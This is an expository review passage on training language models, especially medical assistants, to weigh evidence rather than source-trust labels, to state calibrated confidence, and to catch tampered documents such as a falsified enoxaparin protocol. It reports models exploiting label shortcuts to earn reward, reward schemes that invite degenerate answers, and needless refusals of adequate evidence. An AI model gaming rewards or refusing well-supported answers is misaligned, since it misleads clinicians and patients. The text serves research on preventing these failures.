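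Some systems attach a reliability label to each source, such as "high trust" or "low trust". A model can learn to rely on the label instead of reading the evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested for this by swapping the high and low labels and leaving the evidence text unchanged.

For each factual claim, Su and colleagues' models gave a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence level, and whether to search further. Su and colleagues think the evidence should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect only the confidence and the decision to search. Confidence and searching responded sensibly in nearly every comparison, but swapping the labels alone also changed between 4% and 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. One claim was that people had not practiced social distancing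 at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. A model had the text it needed to refute this claim both times, but it answered "supported" when a Facebook post was labeled low and "refuted", the correct verdict, when the post was labeled high. It gave 95% confidence each time.

Reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and rewards successful attempts, can make this worse. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it increased how often confident verdicts changed, from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the reward made no reference to labels. In the training claims, a low-trust source appeared only when the claim was false, so a model could earn rewards by reading the label.

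Trust-swap augmentation removes the shortcut of judging a claim by its trust labels. Each training claim appears twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped, and the correct verdict is the same both times. A model that judges by the labels will get one of the two wrong, so it can reliably earn the reward only by judging the evidence. The reward does not restrict the model's confidence or its search requests.

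The gains were small. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of confident verdicts that changed fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, with no loss of accuracy. All of the improvement came from claims on which the model had been switching to "not enough information". Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" were as common as before. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the method had no detectable effect. Training used only 311 claims and 25 updates, and a longer run might achieve more. Putting the rule in the prompt instead raised the 4-billion-parameter model's rate to 20.0%. That prompt also included advice against committing to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone, which probably explains most of the rise.

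One objection is that labels are sometimes informative, and a verdict should then depend on them. Su and colleagues accept that a system could reasonably decline to give a verdict when all its sources are unreliable. The objection is stronger in medicine. Retraction doesn't change a paper's text, so the retraction notice may be the only evidence against the paper. If two versions of the enoxaparin protocol give different doses, the word "superseded" on one is a good reason to follow the other. A model that had fully learned to keep labels out of its verdicts would do worse in both cases.

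How much a model should trust a label depends largely on who controls it. A model should learn not to let a label inside a hospital's file determine the dose, because an intruder can edit both the label and the dose recorded there. But the intruder can't alter a retraction notice that the software fetches from the journal. During training, a developer could therefore swap the labels inside documents and leave independently fetched labels, such as retraction notices, unchanged. Nobody seems to have tested this.

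### Rewarding honest confidence

SCOPE and trust-swap augmentation both train a model toward the right answer, but a clinician also needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and it does not penalize overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

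reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose an assistant has read the false enoxaparin protocol and the drug's label, and its best answer is the label's reduced dose, which has an 80% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 |
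| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model does best by stating the true figure, 80%. An answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average when the model states p as its confidence. If the protocol's dose had a 20% chance of being right, it would average at most 0.04, so the model also does best by choosing the more likely answer.

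Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. This happens in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell to zero on one set of questions, compared with 63% when the reward also counted right answers. The penalty must also have a limit. The logarithmic score, another common choice, has no limit on its penalty for confident errors. With that score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. A certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving that instead.

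Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. RLCR cut the gap to 3 points, with accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 after RLCR. Medical questions would be as unfamiliar to this model as those six sets, and a gap of 21 points is still too wide for a doctor to take "80% sure" literally.

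The training removed paragraphs but didn't falsify any. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) later adapted the method to models that use tools and found that the benefit carried over to noisy search results. *CalibraRL* (2026) added a reward for declining to answer, and on general-knowledge questions its models were less truthful without either the confidence term or that reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues against using one reward for both accuracy and calibration because the two objectives conflict, and trains them separately.

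### When the right response is rare

Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that a model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that if a model outputs "95% sure" after every answer, no training attempt will show that "50%" would have received a higher reward. Similarly, if a model almost never objects to a protocol, training has few objections to reward.

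Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this in a puzzle world in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Tiny language models learned from millions of games that a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key it is better to switch to the hammer. When the games included this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, reinforcement learning usually taught it, at least when the model made only a few attempts at each puzzle. When they included it in 1 of 232 or fewer, the models learned it in none of 90 training runs, and reinforcement learning reduced their already small tendency to switch by a quarter to a half.

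Whether the model learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts at the same puzzle included at least one in which it switched and won. The model had an even chance of learning with about 35 such groups. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

The number 35 comes from a toy world and won't carry over exactly, but it allows a rough estimate. Suppose a medical model makes a group of 8 attempts at each question and correctly resists a tampered protocol in 5% of attempts. About a third of the groups with a tampered protocol will then include a success. If 1 question in 1,000 has a tampered protocol, the developer needs about 104,000 questions to get 35 such groups. If half the questions have one, about 210 are enough. The developer therefore has to make tampering far more common in training than it is in hospitals, or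 first teach the response from written examples.

If half the training documents are corrupted, the model's estimates may reflect that rate even where corruption is rare. Suppose the model is well calibrated in training and gives a protocol a 90% chance of being corrupted. Those odds are 9 to 1, and because half the training documents were corrupted, the evidence in the protocol has a likelihood ratio of 9. In a hospital where 1 document in 1,000 is corrupted, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.9%. The developer could correct for this in software, or state the corruption rate in the prompt and vary it during training, although stated rates barely affected the small models that Guo and colleagues tested.

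### What medicine would need

Several teams have trained medical models on related problems. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models illogical requests based on false statements about equivalent drugs. The models initially complied with up to 100% of these requests, but with better prompts and training they rejected nearly all of them. In that study, the falsehood was in the user's request, and the models had the information needed to recognize it.

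In *MedTrust-RAG*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025) used preference training on more than 17,000 medical examples. Some of the rejected responses were needless refusals, in which a model called adequate evidence insufficient. Training against these refusals guards against one kind of blanket distrust. But the training addresses irrelevant or inadequate documents, not tampered ones, and it teaches the model to base its reasoning on whatever the documents state.

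*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying corrupted evidence. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to interview simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis. Some of the images the model received were of the wrong type or the wrong part of the body. Reinforcement learning raised diagnostic accuracy from 24.7% to 37.1%, but the model caught fewer of the mismatched images. Its catch rate fell from 92.2% to 82.2% for the wrong type of image and from 73.3% to 52.6% for the wrong part of the body. False alarms also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%.

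Zhan and colleagues describe this as a decline in detection, but it may be closer to a change in the model's threshold for raising an alarm, because each alarm became somewhat better evidence of a mismatch. For images of the wrong body part, the likelihood ratio rose from about 19 to 24. If 1 image in 1,000 were mismatched, the trained model would raise about 80 fewer false alarms for each additional mismatch it missed. That might be a good exchange for an image that is easy to fix, but a terrible one for an anticoagulant. Training for better diagnoses unintentionally changed how readily the model raised alarms, so developers should repeat a matched test after every later round of training.

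Some medical training discourages selective trust. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) withholds the reward for a right answer unless the model's claims follow from the retrieved text. This usefully discourages the model from guessing and then adding a citation that doesn't support the guess. But if the only retrieved text is the false enoxaparin protocol, a model that gives the label's dose from memory would lose the reward for a right answer, while one that repeats the protocol's 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours could still earn the separate reward for faithfulness. A developer could avoid this by letting the model look up the label and cite it.

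No published study seems to have trained a medical model on a mix of sound and altered protocols or charts, so the evidence for using SCOPE, trust-swap augmentation or RLCR this way comes from other subjects. The biggest change would be to how SCOPE selects questions, because it uses ones that the model can answer without a source, which excludes new guidance and everything in a patient's chart. To keep the training from always favoring the model's memory, a medical version would also need examples of genuine revisions, in which the preferred response follows the new document and the rejected one repeats the old advice.

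The preferred responses would also have to do more than give the right answer, for example by flagging the false enoxaparin dose or suggesting a question about allergies before a first dose of penicillin. A program can't grade such responses by matching an option letter, so clinicians would have to write or review many of them. RLCR would need cases where the truth about the patient is known, which in practice means simulated charts.

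Finally, the developer should reserve some kinds of alteration for testing. Su and colleagues tried adding a reward for giving the same verdict before and after the swap. The reward made verdict changes a little less frequent on the swap used in training, but when they tested the model by lowering the labels one step instead, it did about a point worse than with trust-swap augmentation alone. A medical model trained only on changed doses could likewise learn to spot changed doses and still miss a deleted warning.
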